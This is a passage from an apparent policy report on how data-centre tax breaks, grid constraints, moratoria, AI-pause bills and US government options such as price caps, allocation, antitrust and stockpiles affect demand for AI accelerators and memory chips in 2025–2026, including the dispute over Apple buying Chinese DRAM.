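Since July 2025, American companies have been able to deduct the whole cost of a server from their taxable profit in its first year. Under the ordinary schedule, they would deduct 20 per cent in that year and the rest over the next five. On $100 billion of servers, at the 21 per cent corporate tax rate, the first year's tax bill falls by $21 billion instead of $4.2 billion.

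A company that writes off a server early deducts less in later years, so its gain is the use of the money in the meantime. At an interest rate of 8 per cent, that is worth about 2.6 per cent of the server's price. If orders rise by 0.2 to 0.7 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in cost, the write-off increases them by less than 2 per cent. *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, a summary from the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, reports that five large technology companies were due to raise their investment by 75 per cent in 2026. The tax law can explain very little of that increase.

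US states compete for data centres by exempting them from sales tax. *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* (Hong, 2026) lists 36 states with tax incentives, while *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* (Robinson, 2026) gives 38 to 40 as the number that exempt servers, cooling equipment and electricity. Texas gives up more than $1 billion a year, according to *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026). At the state's 6.25 per cent rate, that is at least $16 billion of untaxed purchases a year.

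By July, Texas had audited 20 of the 138 data centres that qualified for its sales tax exemption, and six of those 20 had broken the conditions, according to Cobler (2026), in *Texas’ multibillion-dollar sales tax exemption for data centers is growing*.

These exemptions mostly move demand from one state to another. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2019 that 90 per cent of the data-centre investment that received the state's exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. Much of it would presumably have gone to another state and used the same chips. At least 36 states offer similar exemptions, so each gives up revenue largely to match its neighbours.

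Some states are now repealing or changing their tax exemptions for data centres, which could raise the cost of new projects by 7 per cent or more, according to Collins (2026) in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions*. If IT equipment makes up 78 per cent of spending, as CCIA reports, a tax on that equipment alone would have to be 9 per cent to add 7 per cent to the total. The 7 per cent estimate is therefore plausible where combined state and local rates are high, or where the tax also covers cooling and building materials.

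Repealing exemptions for data centres is politically difficult even where both parties need the money for their budgets. In Pennsylvania, both chambers passed language repealing the exemption in June, but it never reached the governor, according to Direct Message News' *Pennsylvania is on track to forgo close to $2 billion by 2031* (2026). The state changed the exemption from a refund to a waiver in 2021 and stopped tracking individual claims, so it cannot say exactly how much each company saves.

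Washington State's lawmakers have gone further and ended the exemption for replacement servers, a change the governor's office expects to raise $60 million a year, Robinson reports. At the state's 6.5 per cent rate, that implies spending of about $900 million a year on replacement servers. Governor Bob Ferguson now proposes to end the remaining exemption, for new data centres, which would raise more than $25 million a year. The legislature has yet to vote on the proposal.

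China uses electricity prices to steer data centres towards domestic AI chips. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that provinces including Gansu and Guizhou were cutting power bills by up to half for data centres that ran on these chips. The discount offsets the chips' higher electricity use, so it moves orders from Nvidia to Huawei.

### Public computing and government purchases

Governments can also buy accelerators themselves. In 2025 the European Commission planned up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and a €20 billion fund to attract private money. South Korea's government planned to obtain 50,000 Nvidia accelerators under an agreement announced in October 2025. The US Department of Energy announced a machine with 100,000 accelerators at Argonne National Laboratory that month.

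The five European sites together would hold 500,000 accelerators, equivalent to between one and two gigawatts of capacity. The world's data centres are due to add about 120 gigawatts by 2030. A programme of this size matters to European researchers who cannot afford to rent from American companies, but it adds little to world demand. During a shortage, most of its chips would otherwise go to other buyers.

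Government purchases of AI services add even less to demand. Fortune reported in September 2026 that the Pentagon was giving three million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok. A year earlier, OpenAI had said that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. A government has more influence as a customer when it contracts for computing years ahead, because a developer can use the contract to borrow money for a data centre. The contract then raises chip orders before anyone uses the service.

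### Where the grid already limits building

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Global Issues' *AI datacentres pose growing threat to electricity systems worldwide* (2026). In its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook*, the IEA expects them to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

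According to the outlook's figures, summarised in *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026), more than three-quarters of the 120 gigawatts of new capacity would power AI servers, and just 93 large AI sites now under construction would need about 50 gigawatts, roughly Great Britain's peak electricity demand. At 300,000 accelerators per gigawatt, those sites would hold 15 million accelerators, whose memory would take at least two-fifths of the world's annual DRAM wafer capacity.

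In several major markets, announced data centres would need more power than the whole local system now supplies at its peak. A data centre takes two or three years to build, but a high-voltage line or substation takes about twice as long, and a wider grid expansion can take 10 to 15 years. Transformers that used to arrive within a year now take two to four years. As a result, some data centres are finished before they have power.

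AI chips and power are both scarce worldwide. According to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, the IEA's earlier 2026 report identified shortages of advanced chips, gas turbines, transformers and grid connections. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, concludes that power grids, rather than AI chips, are the bottleneck, but this is true only in some places, such as Northern Virginia.

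That earlier report provides some evidence that physical limits reduce demand. The IEA lowered the near-term part of its fastest-growth scenario because of constraints on building, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter by a reviewer of the agency's first AI report. But the agency's central forecast for 2030 barely changed, rising from 945 to 950 terawatt-hours.

Announced projects are a poor guide to chip orders. Developers often apply for power in several places and build in one, so a failed application does not necessarily mean a cancelled server order. More than half of the announced power capacity is unlikely to exist by 2035, according to Rystad Energy's *Renewables and Power Outlook 2026* (2026). Rystad expects data centres to use 4 per cent of the world's electricity by then, while BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) expects 7 per cent.

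Developers also avoid the queue by building their own gas-fired power plants. BloombergNEF calculates that if companies built and ran all the plants announced beside American data centres, this would add emissions equal to 10 per cent of the US power sector's 2025 total. Turbine makers' order books are full for three years, according to Rystad, so new projects cannot use this option quickly.

A power limit can increase orders for the newest accelerators. An H200 draws up to 700 watts and a B200 about 1,000, but the B200 has more than twice the H200's TPP. Replacing H200s with B200s therefore provides about 60 per cent more computing from the same electricity, which gives an operator that cannot connect a new building to the grid a stronger reason to replace the chips in its existing one.

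### Moratoria

On 14 July 2026, New York became the first American state to impose a statewide moratorium on large new data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul's executive order stops new data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more (Stanciuc, 2026, *New York freezes new data centres for a year*). It lasts up to a year while officials write rules to protect the grid and the environment (ABC11, 2026, *New York won't build big data centers for a year*). The legislature had passed its own one-year halt on permits in June, along with protections for households (French, 2026, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*).

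New York's statewide moratorium on data centres delayed far less development than the state's queue for grid connections would suggest. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that more than 12 gigawatts of large projects, including data centres, were seeking connections. *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (Bisnow, 2026) reports that the moratorium stopped $10 billion of development. That would pay for about 0.2 gigawatts if it includes servers, or perhaps 0.5 gigawatts if it covers only buildings and power equipment.

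The pause has had no visible effect on chip orders. It took effect two weeks into the third quarter, and in that quarter DRAM shipments rose by 4 per cent and cloud companies ordered extra server memory. Half a gigawatt of data centres would need less than half a per cent of a year's DRAM capacity, too little to notice in those figures, and the affected companies could use the chips in other states.

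Long and Webb (2026) reported in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* that industry representatives fear other states will copy New York. Legislators in 14 states have introduced restrictions on new data centres, according to Data Center Watch. Maine's legislature approved a statewide moratorium earlier in 2026, but the governor vetoed it. Until New York acted, counties and towns had imposed nearly all American restrictions. Developers could often avoid these local restrictions by moving a few miles.

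Singapore is the clearest case of a moratorium that moved demand abroad. Its government stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and began accepting a small number again in 2022. Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, had almost no data centres in 2021 and is now one of the largest clusters in Asia. Operators there had more land and power and could serve Singapore's customers over short cables. The accelerators went to Malaysia instead, which is partly why US export officials now watch shipments there closely.

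In Ireland, by contrast, grid restrictions delayed new data centres for several years but did not stop purchases of new servers. In 2021 the regulator tightened the rules for grid connections, and the grid operator in practice stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin. Companies with existing connections kept filling their buildings with servers, and data centres' share of Irish electricity use rose from 14 per cent in 2021 to 22 per cent in 2024. In December 2025 the regulator opened the way for new sites that can supply their own power.

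### Connection rules and electricity taxes

Most governments ration power without banning data centres. BloombergNEF groups the rules into seven types. The effects on chip orders in the last column of the table are inferred from how each rule works, because nobody has measured them directly.

| Rule | What it means for a project | Likely effect on chip orders |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum maturity | The developer must show that the project is ready before it can join the queue | Removes speculative requests, few real orders |
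| Competition for capacity | Officials choose the most strategically important projects | Moves orders to the chosen companies |
| Financial commitment | The developer risks its own money to keep its place | Weaker developers drop out |
| Cluster study | The grid operator assesses many requests together | Depends on whether decisions come sooner |
| Bring your own generation | The developer supplies power plants with the project | Faster for companies that can get turbines |
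| Flexible connection | The site cuts its use when the grid is short | Earlier orders |
| Special economic zone | Permits come faster near spare grid capacity | Moves orders to the zone |

Ohio's experience shows that much of the demand for power is speculative. Since 2025 the utility AEP Ohio has required large new data centres to pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The requests in its queue then fell from 30 gigawatts to 13. At 300,000 accelerators per gigawatt, the 17 gigawatts withdrawn would have powered about five million accelerators. Probably few developers had ordered chips for sites they gave up when asked to commit money.

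Texas has tried assessing its applications in groups. BloombergNEF found no evidence yet that this process, called Batch Zero, has had a positive effect.

Flexible connections are more promising for governments that want both data centres and stable grids. The grid needs its full capacity for only a few hours a year, mostly on very hot or cold days, so a data centre that can cut its use in those hours can connect before the utility builds new lines. Training AI models suits this arrangement fairly well because an operator can save its progress and resume later, but it cannot delay answers to customers for hours.

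Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, has approved the first statewide American tax on data centres' electricity use, according to Taylor (2026) in *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*. The state kept its sales-tax exemption for servers, so it now taxes the electricity they use while subsidising their purchase.

An electricity tax would have to be very high to affect chip orders. At an illustrative rate of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, a 1-gigawatt data centre running all year would pay about $88 million. Its $35 billion of Nvidia equipment, written off over five years, costs $7 billion a year, or 80 times as much. A tax on computing itself, for example on the TPP installed in a building, could be much heavier because it would apply to this more expensive equipment. American states have come closest to such a tax by ending a sales-tax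 exemption, which results in a single payment.

Like a server tariff, a national tax on installed computing would move data centres abroad unless it also covered American companies' foreign sites. The January chip tariff exempts large data centres because of the same worry.

### A 1-gigawatt project, one year late

If a missing grid connection delays the opening of a cloud company's 1-gigawatt data centre from 2027 to 2028, the effect on chip buyers depends on what the company does with the 300,000 accelerators intended for it and their 86 million gigabytes of HBM.

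The hyperscaler could give up its place in the queue. Nvidia would then sell the accelerators to another customer, probably another hyperscaler. Under the earlier assumptions, releasing nearly 1 per cent of the world's DRAM capacity would lower memory prices by a little under 2 per cent for the year, and other buyers would take up about 94 per cent of the released capacity.

Carmakers and laptop makers would benefit only if the company cancelled early enough. HBM that is already mounted beside an accelerator is useless to them. But the 225 million gigabytes planned for the CPUs are the low-power type used in phones and thin laptops, enough for 14 million laptops with 16 gigabytes each. If the memory makers had not yet started the HBM wafers, they could also use those wafers to make ordinary DRAM for another 16 million laptops.

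The company could also take delivery and store the chips. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on a podcast in November 2025 that Microsoft had chips in inventory that it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power. Storing chips keeps the memory in them from everyone else. Leaving the Nvidia equipment idle for a year would also waste about $7 billion of its value.

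A large operator would more likely install the accelerators in another of its data centres, or rent space from a specialist such as CoreWeave. The delay would then have no effect on chip orders. A smaller developer with only one site has fewer options, and its lenders may force it to cancel.

When the data centre opens in 2028, the company needs accelerators again. Over the two years, it may buy as many as it would have without the delay, and probably better ones. But the delay has moved the purchase from a year of shortage to a year when new memory fabs should begin production. A temporary delay could therefore help device makers in 2027, even though it would not reduce the number of data centres in the long run.

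The delay would have to cover many projects to make much difference. Adding 120 gigawatts over five years means 24 gigawatts a year, which would use about a fifth of the world's DRAM wafer capacity at the ratios above. If half of the new sites were in the United States, a one-year national pause would affect about a tenth of world capacity. Data centres buy at least half of all memory, so much of what they buy beyond that fifth probably goes into existing buildings and ordinary servers, which a moratorium on new sites would not affect.

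### Pausing AI development

Bills to pause AI development would limit how companies can use their chips. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to the magazine Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Congress has not passed the bill, so its effect on chip orders is unknown.

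Accelerators stay in use during a pause in training because developers also use them for experiments and inference, not only for the final training of new models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $2 billion on inference. Most of the rest went to research rather than the final training of released models.

A developer with 100 accelerators might use 30 for inference, 60 for experiments and 10 for final training runs. A law that stopped only the final runs would free 10 accelerators, which the developer could use to serve more customers or run more experiments. In 2026, when customers are waiting for computing, it would have little reason to cancel chip orders.

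A law that also stopped the experiments would free 70 accelerators. To keep them all busy, the developer would have to increase the number it uses for inference from 30 to 100, probably by charging much lower prices. Some of its orders for the following year would look unnecessary, and those chips would go to companies the law did not cover. A cloud company that rents its accelerators to hospitals, banks and film studios would be affected less than a specialised AI developer.

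The effect of a pause on chip demand depends as much on how broadly the law defines the AI it covers as on how long the pause lasts. If Reason is right that the Sanders–Casar bill would make some of today's AI systems illegal, developers would also lose inference revenue, and chip orders would fall sharply. Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. Companies could comply with the narrower ban and still use the same accelerators to serve paying customers.

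A long pause could still reduce chip demand by lowering expectations of future AI use. Hyperscalers order accelerators for 2028 partly because they expect better models to attract more users. If Congress stopped those models from appearing, lenders would finance fewer data centres, and memory makers might postpone building new fabs. A pause of a few months would leave most of those plans unchanged.

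Limits on computing capacity, unlike limits on training, apply whatever the chips are used for. The national moratorium on data-centre construction that Sanders called for in December 2025 would have stopped a hospital's new servers as well as an AI laboratory's. Officials can enforce a capacity limit by inspecting buildings and reading electricity meters. To enforce a limit on training, they would have to know which programs are running, and a developer could describe a training run as an experiment. But a limit on new buildings would leave the accelerators in existing ones available for training, including for the most advanced models that the moratorium was supposed to prevent.

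## Government intervention in the memory market

Limits on data centres can free memory for other buyers, but only after months or years. In 2026, American companies that needed memory asked the US government for faster help, while chipmakers replied that it should leave prices and production alone.

### What each side wanted

On 14 April Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican from Ohio, warned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that memory shortages could stop car plants in the state as early as May. By Moreno's figures, the car industry supports nearly one in ten jobs in Ohio. He urged Lutnick to work with Micron, Samsung and SK hynix until American carmakers had all the memory they needed. He did not ask for restrictions on sales abroad, although his office published the letter as *Moreno Calls to Restrict Sale of Memory Chips Abroad* (2026).

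Nine trade associations wrote to Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 3 June: four for cable and telecoms companies, two for medical device makers, two for retailers and one for carmakers. NCTA's *Industry Coalition Letter re Memory Shortage* (2026) lists seven requests, including more memory plants in the United States and allied countries, and faster approval for products redesigned around different chips. The associations did not ask for price caps, and the closest they came to asking for rationing was a request for capacity that "adequately serves all segments of the market". An administration that treats AI as a national priority was unlikely to ration memory for data centres, and the associations' members still had to buy from the same three suppliers.

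Later that month, Apple asked the US government for approval to buy DRAM from China's CXMT, according to *Apple wants US approval to buy chips from CXMT* (Constantin, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. Apple had just raised MacBook and iPad prices. The option of buying from a fourth supplier would also help it bargain with the other three.

SEMI, the chip industry's association, replied on 1 July in *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026). It warned that interventions in pricing or capacity could prolong "the demand downturn", though demand was at a record that year. CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* describes chipmakers as warning that intervention could make the shortage worse. Instead, SEMI proposed tax relief on electronics, a longer tax credit for chip plants and lighter permitting.

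Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, which profit from high memory prices, all belong to the trade group SEMI, according to *Chipmakers urge White House to avoid broad memory market interventions* (Deutscher, 2026). SEMI also represents the companies that sell machines to new fabs. It says memory makers are expanding as fast as they can, and expects them to spend $37 billion on DRAM equipment in 2026, 29 per cent more than in 2025. That is only about a fifth of what DRAM makers earned in the third quarter, though a lack of clean rooms limits how many machines they can install.

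None of the main options would add much memory within a year, because the fabs are full. The table compares their likely effects.

| Option | Output within a year | Output after several years | Demand | Who gets more memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price cap | Slightly lower | Lower | Higher | Customers the makers prefer |
| Compulsory allocation | Same | Little change | Same | Buyers the government names |
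| Antitrust case | Same | Higher if makers were colluding | Same | Nobody at first |
| Stockpile | Same | Slightly higher | Higher while it fills | Buyers in a later shortage |
| Tax relief for device buyers | Almost the same | Slightly higher | Higher | Buyers who get the relief |
| Chinese memory | Same while Chinese fabs are full | Higher | Same | Buyers who sign with Chinese makers |

### Price caps

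An American price cap would need a new law. The Defense Production Act of 1950, the source of many of the president's economic emergency powers, does not permit price controls unless Congress authorises them by joint resolution.

The argument for a temporary price cap is that it would reduce output only slightly at first. With the short-run elasticities used earlier, halving the price of memory worldwide would reduce production by about 2 per cent. But buyers would want about 41 per cent more, so makers would have to refuse many orders. They would probably serve their largest customers first, and a small laptop maker might find no supplier willing to sell to it at the capped price.

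A cap on ordinary DRAM alone could also push makers towards HBM. At the three-to-one wafer ratio, HBM4 at $5.50 per gigabit, the top of TrendForce's forecast for 2027, earns as much per wafer as ordinary DRAM at about $1.83. Capping ordinary DRAM at $1.50 would then give makers reason to switch wafers to HBM. If HBM4 sold for $3, the bottom of the forecast, only a cap below $1 would have that effect.

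A price cap that applied only in the United States would fail sooner, because Samsung could sell the same chips in Germany at the full price. American buyers with long-term agreements could insist on delivery, but most of them are already protected from price rises, and the buyers who most need a cap have no contract to enforce.

Over several years, a price cap would also lead memory makers to build less capacity. If they expected the cap to halve the price permanently, and capacity fell in proportion to price, they would build about half as much as they otherwise would.

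### The price floors of 1986

The US government has managed DRAM prices before, but that intervention raised them. Japanese companies took most of the world market in the early 1980s. When demand slumped in 1985, prices collapsed, and Intel and most other American makers stopped producing DRAM. American chip companies accused their Japanese rivals of dumping (selling abroad below cost or below the price at home). The US government investigated, and in September 1986 the two countries settled the main cases with the US–Japan Semiconductor Agreement.

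Under the agreement, the Commerce Department collected cost data from each Japanese company and used it every quarter to calculate that company's minimum price in the United States, including a profit margin. More efficient companies therefore had lower minimum prices. Japan's trade ministry also agreed to monitor export prices in other countries. Otherwise, Japanese companies could have sold cheap chips to manufacturers in Singapore or Taiwan, which could have put them into computers bound for the United States. A side letter set out the American expectation that foreign companies' share of the Japanese chip market would reach about 20 per cent in five years, roughly double its level at the time.

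The price floors did not fully hold at first, and cheap chips kept appearing in other Asian markets. The Japanese ministry then pressed companies to cut production in early 1987. In April President Reagan imposed 100 per cent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods, saying Japan was breaking the agreement. Demand for computers was recovering as Japanese output fell, and DRAM became scarce. Its price, which had fallen almost every year since the early 1970s, rose in 1988.

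Economists disagree about how much of that rise the agreement caused, because the recovery in demand would have raised prices anyway. It is clearer who gained. Japanese makers earned large profits that helped pay for their next generation of chips. Samsung, a newcomer that the price floors did not cover, earned its first large profits on DRAM. Micron and Texas Instruments, the main American companies still selling DRAM, gained too, while American computer makers paid more for DRAM.

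The high prices did not bring in many new American producers. In 1989 a group of American chip and computer companies planned a joint DRAM maker called US Memories, but prices fell again, computer makers lost interest, and the group gave up in January 1990.

The agreement also needed Tokyo's help, since the factories were in Japan. The European Community complained that Japan was raising prices for European buyers, and in 1988 a GATT panel ruled that Japan's controls on exports to other countries broke world trade rules. When the United States and Japan renewed the agreement in 1991, they dropped the price floors. A price cap in 2026 would need similar help from Seoul, but this time it would reduce the profits of South Korean companies.

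### Allocation and the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies in the United States to accept "rated" orders and fill them before ordinary ones. The Defense Department places about 300,000 rated orders a year, most of them routine. The president can also allocate materials directly, but can control a material's general distribution in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that meeting defence needs would otherwise cause hardship for civilians. The law's definition of national defence includes critical infrastructure. Congress has to renew most of these powers periodically.

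A rated order moves the customer up the queue but does not lower the price. A hospital supplier with priority would get its chips but still pay the seller's usual price.

The pandemic showed how far the Act reaches. In March 2020 President Trump used it to order General Motors to make ventilators. The next month the administration pressed 3M to import more masks from its Asian plants and stop exporting American-made ones to Canada and Latin America. 3M warned that other governments would retaliate, leaving the United States with fewer masks. The two sides agreed that 3M would import about 167 million masks, and 3M kept exporting.

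The US government would struggle to direct memory supply because almost all the factories are abroad. Samsung and SK hynix make no memory in the United States, as Senator Bernie Moreno's office noted, and the president cannot order a fab in Korea to serve American customers. Micron makes less than 2 per cent of its memory in the country, according to CSIS. Since it earns about 21 per cent of world DRAM revenue, that would put American output below half a per cent of the world total. In 2024 the Commerce Department used the same 2 per cent for the American share of the world's advanced memory, a higher but still very small share. It is legally unclear whether a presidential order could bind Micron's plants in Taiwan, Japan and Singapore.

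Carmakers would need little memory, however. American plants build roughly 10 million cars and light trucks a year. If each carried 16 gigabytes of DRAM, together they would use 160 million gigabytes, or 0.3 per cent of world output. Diverting all of that from data centres would reduce their supply by less than 1 per cent.

Getting the right chips is harder. Cars mostly use older types of memory, and carmakers test each component for a long time before approving it, so cancelling a data centre's order for new server memory would not help them much. Micron's plant in Virginia makes older types, but a rated order there would mainly protect existing customers.

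A diplomatic request may work better for such a small share. When carmakers ran short of chips in early 2021, the American, German and Japanese governments asked Taiwan for help. TSMC then said it would make about 60 per cent more microcontrollers, the small processors that run a car's systems, than in 2020. Samsung could do something similar for memory, with little effect on the supply to its AI customers.

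Memory makers could not agree among themselves on who should get chips, because antitrust law bars competitors from dividing up customers. Under the Defense Production Act, however, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement that gives its members a defence against antitrust suits. FEMA, the federal emergency agency, set one up for pandemic supplies in August 2020. Such an agreement would fit the associations' request that the administration work with both chipmakers and buyers.

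### Antitrust cases against three sellers

By July 2026, rising memory prices had become an antitrust concern, according to *AI memory boom turns price hikes into antitrust flashpoint across supply chain* (Yu, 2026). Buyers have reason to be suspicious, because DRAM makers have fixed prices before.

Between 1999 and 2002, sales managers at competing memory makers agreed on what to charge large computer companies, including Dell, Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM and Apple. The US Justice Department's investigation became public in June 2002. Four companies pleaded guilty between 2004 and 2006.

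| Company | US criminal fine |
|---|---|
| Samsung | $300 million |
| Hynix (now SK hynix) | $185 million |
| Infineon | $160 million |
| Elpida | $84 million |

Several managers went to prison. Micron had also taken part in the cartel but avoided a fine by cooperating with prosecutors. The European Commission fined nine makers a total of €331 million in 2010, eight years after the cartel ended.

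A similar case over 2026 prices might therefore reach a verdict around 2030, after the shortage is expected to end. The fines would also need to be much larger to matter. At its third-quarter rate, Samsung takes in $300 million in DRAM revenue in about nine hours. US law allows courts to set a fine at twice the gain or loss from the crime, so a penalty today could be far larger.

Prosecutors would also need evidence of an agreement. With only three large sellers, each can see that the others are expanding slowly and decide to do the same, which is legal if they do not coordinate. American buyers sued Samsung, SK hynix and Micron over the price rises of 2016–18, arguing that the companies had limited output together. A court dismissed the case, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022 because the companies could have behaved similarly without coordinating.

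An investigation during the shortage could still give prosecutors access to the makers' expansion plans and messages. Those documents could show whether output is growing slowly because makers lack clean rooms or because they agreed to limit it. The threat of prosecution might also discourage makers from jointly delaying new fabs when prices begin to fall.

A government inquiry is a cheaper way to get some of this information. Tews (2026), in *Financial Markets Are Sounding the Alarm on Memory Chips*, proposed one for the car, defence, medical and consumer electronics industries. The Commerce Department made a similar request in 2021, when it asked chipmakers and their customers for data on stocks and orders. Replies were voluntary, but the commerce secretary at the time said she might use the Defense Production Act if too few companies replied.

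### Stockpiles

A government could buy memory and release it in a shortage, as it does with oil, but filling a reserve now would make the shortage worse. If buyers other than data centres take half of world output, several governments wanting to hold one month's supply for them would need about 2.1 billion gigabytes, which would cost $32 billion at the third quarter's average price. Filling the reserve within a year would take about 4 per cent of world output and raise prices by about 8 per cent.

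A reserve for a single industry is more practical. Three months of DRAM for American car plants would cost about $600 million on the assumptions above, and buying it would barely affect the world price. The best time to buy would be after prices fall, and the reserve should hold older types of memory that carmakers and medical device companies expect to use for a decade. Memory for phones and servers goes out of date too quickly to store for long.

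Companies already hold their own stocks, which have probably made the 2026 shortage worse. *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes reports of hoarding by everyone from street traders to major manufacturers. The US Defense Production Act forbids hoarding of materials that the president designates, as he did with masks in 2020. To apply it to memory, officials would have to decide when a sensible reserve becomes a hoard. For example, a cloud company with six months of chips for a data centre that has no power yet could be hoarding or keeping a sensible reserve.

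Buying memory when prices are near their peak is risky for companies as well. In 1988 Apple bought a large stock of DRAM near the peak of the shortage. Prices fell within months, and Apple's profits dropped early the next year.

### Tax relief for device buyers

As an alternative, SEMI suggested credits or deductions for people who buy certain electronics, and tax measures to keep higher costs from shrinking companies' equipment budgets. Depending on how Congress wrote them, the company tax measures could also subsidise cloud companies' server purchases.

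Relief for device buyers would help its recipients, but partly at other buyers' expense. Suppose American device buyers take 10 per cent of the world's memory, their price elasticity of demand is 0.2, and Congress gives them a credit worth a tenth of the cost of the memory in each device. They would buy about 2 per cent more memory. Fabs could make hardly any of the extra memory, so nearly all of it would come from other buyers, and the world price would rise by about 0.4 per cent.

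Memory makers would collect that small price increase on all their sales. If every buyer paid the market price, makers' revenue would rise by about 40 cents for each dollar of credit, and about 36 of those cents would come from buyers without the credit. If every government gave the same credit to every buyer, makers would receive about 94 per cent of the money, because everyone would be bidding for the same chips.

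SEMI's members would therefore gain from the policy SEMI recommends. The short-term credit SEMI asked for would also end before a new fab opened.

SEMI and the nine associations both support one measure that would not raise demand, which is faster regulatory approval of products redesigned to use newer memory. For example, a medical device approved with an old type of DRAM may need fresh approval if the maker changes the chip. Newer generations fit more bits on each wafer, so each switch would free a little wafer capacity.

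### The dispute over Chinese memory

Apple can buy memory from CXMT or YMTC, the Chinese maker of NAND, without breaking American law. Both companies are on government lists, but the lists have different effects.

| List or law | CXMT | YMTC | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List (Commerce Department) | No | Yes, since 2022 | Sending the company American goods or technology without a licence |
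| Section 1260H list (Pentagon) | Yes | Yes | Mainly the Pentagon's own contracts; it marks companies as linked to China's military |
| Section 5949 of the 2023 defence act | Yes | Yes | Federal purchases of products with their chips, from December 2027 |

A separate export rule restricts American technology for CXMT's advanced production. According to CSIS, the Pentagon removed both companies from its list in February without explanation, and then put them back.

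These export controls affect a buyer that wants a customised chip. An American company needs a licence before it shares the necessary product information with either maker, according to *Why the US cannot stop Apple buying Chinese memory chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). Standard chips require no such exchange, and Apple's chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, said there was little customisation in the memory Apple uses.

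Apple wanted an assurance that the Commerce Department would not add CXMT to the Entity List. A listing would still allow purchases, as YMTC's case shows, but would make it harder for Apple to solve technical problems with CXMT after designing a phone around its chips. The Standard's *Trump Administration urges Apple not to buy memory chips from China*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Apple has been testing CXMT's memory for iPhones and MacBooks sold in China, and that HP and Acer already ship laptops with CXMT memory to customers outside the United States.

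Supporters of these purchases argue that another supplier would ease the shortage for makers of ordinary consumer products. An analyst at the consultancy SemiAnalysis said in The Wire China's *Amid a Global Memory Chip Supply Crunch, Is China the Answer?* (2026) that interest in CXMT's memory is growing despite companies' political worries. Chinese experts quoted in the state-run Global Times describe the American lists as shackles the United States has put on its own industry (Qi (2026), in *Apple reportedly seeks clearance to source CXMT chips*).

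Seven senators from both parties argued against Apple buying memory from the Chinese company CXMT in a *Letter to Apple CEO Tim Cook re PRC Memory Producers* (2026), which Senator Chuck Schumer's office published on 29 July. State-owned shareholders held more than 35 per cent of CXMT before its planned stock market listing, and the senators say state money kept it going through years of losses. They expect China to do in memory what they say it did in steel, batteries and shipbuilding, where subsidised companies sold below market prices until rivals closed. They also doubt that Apple would use CXMT's chips only in China, because once it had approved a part it could easily use that part everywhere.

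Members of the House of Representatives also objected. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, and the Democrat George Whitesides asked Lutnick to consider adding CXMT to the Entity List (House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026)). They also wanted to bar American companies from using either maker's memory in AI systems, data centres, federal computers and critical infrastructure. The proposed ban did not mention phones or laptops, so it might not have stopped Apple.

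In the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Letter to Commerce on Memory* (2026), Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the Commerce Department discouraged Samsung and SK hynix from building in the United States by delaying promised subsidies. Those delays cannot explain much of the 2026 shortage, because neither of Khanna's main examples, an SK hynix plant for packaging HBM and a Samsung plant for logic chips, would have made ordinary DRAM.

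Both sides may overstate how much Apple's decision would change in the short run. If Apple sells 45 million iPhones a year in China, each with 12 gigabytes of DRAM, it would need 540 million gigabytes for them. That is roughly 12 per cent of CXMT's output, if CXMT's share of bits matches its 9 per cent share of revenue. CXMT already sells what it makes, so Chinese phone makers would lose some supply and turn to Samsung and Micron. Apple would buy less from those two, and the total would stay the same.

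CXMT's prices support this view. The senators say that some are higher than its rivals' and that CXMT recently raised prices for existing customers. Apple would gain a more secure supply and more bargaining power, but probably not much of a discount. The stakes are larger after 2028, because orders from Apple would help CXMT finance new fabs. These would add supply that buyers everywhere would welcome, but would also increase the dependence on China that the senators fear. *China is poised to gain as global memory makers pivot*, from the German research institute MERICS, describes the same risk for European carmakers and industrial companies, which need cheap, older memory.

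Lutnick rejected Apple's plan on 14 August. He told the Wall Street Journal that the administration was "not in favor of that" and had told Apple so "plainly". He wanted "other solutions", and had earlier threatened memory makers with a 100 per cent tariff unless they built plants in the United States, according to PC Gamer's *Spraying kerosene over the DRAM inferno*. New plants would not lower Apple's costs in 2026 or 2027.

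Lutnick's refusal has no legal force but may still work. In 2022 Apple considered using YMTC's NAND in the iPhone and backed away after members of Congress objected. Apple also has other business before the administration, including the tariffs on its imports. American companies still had the choice in November, according to *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Williams, 2026).

### What governments have done so far

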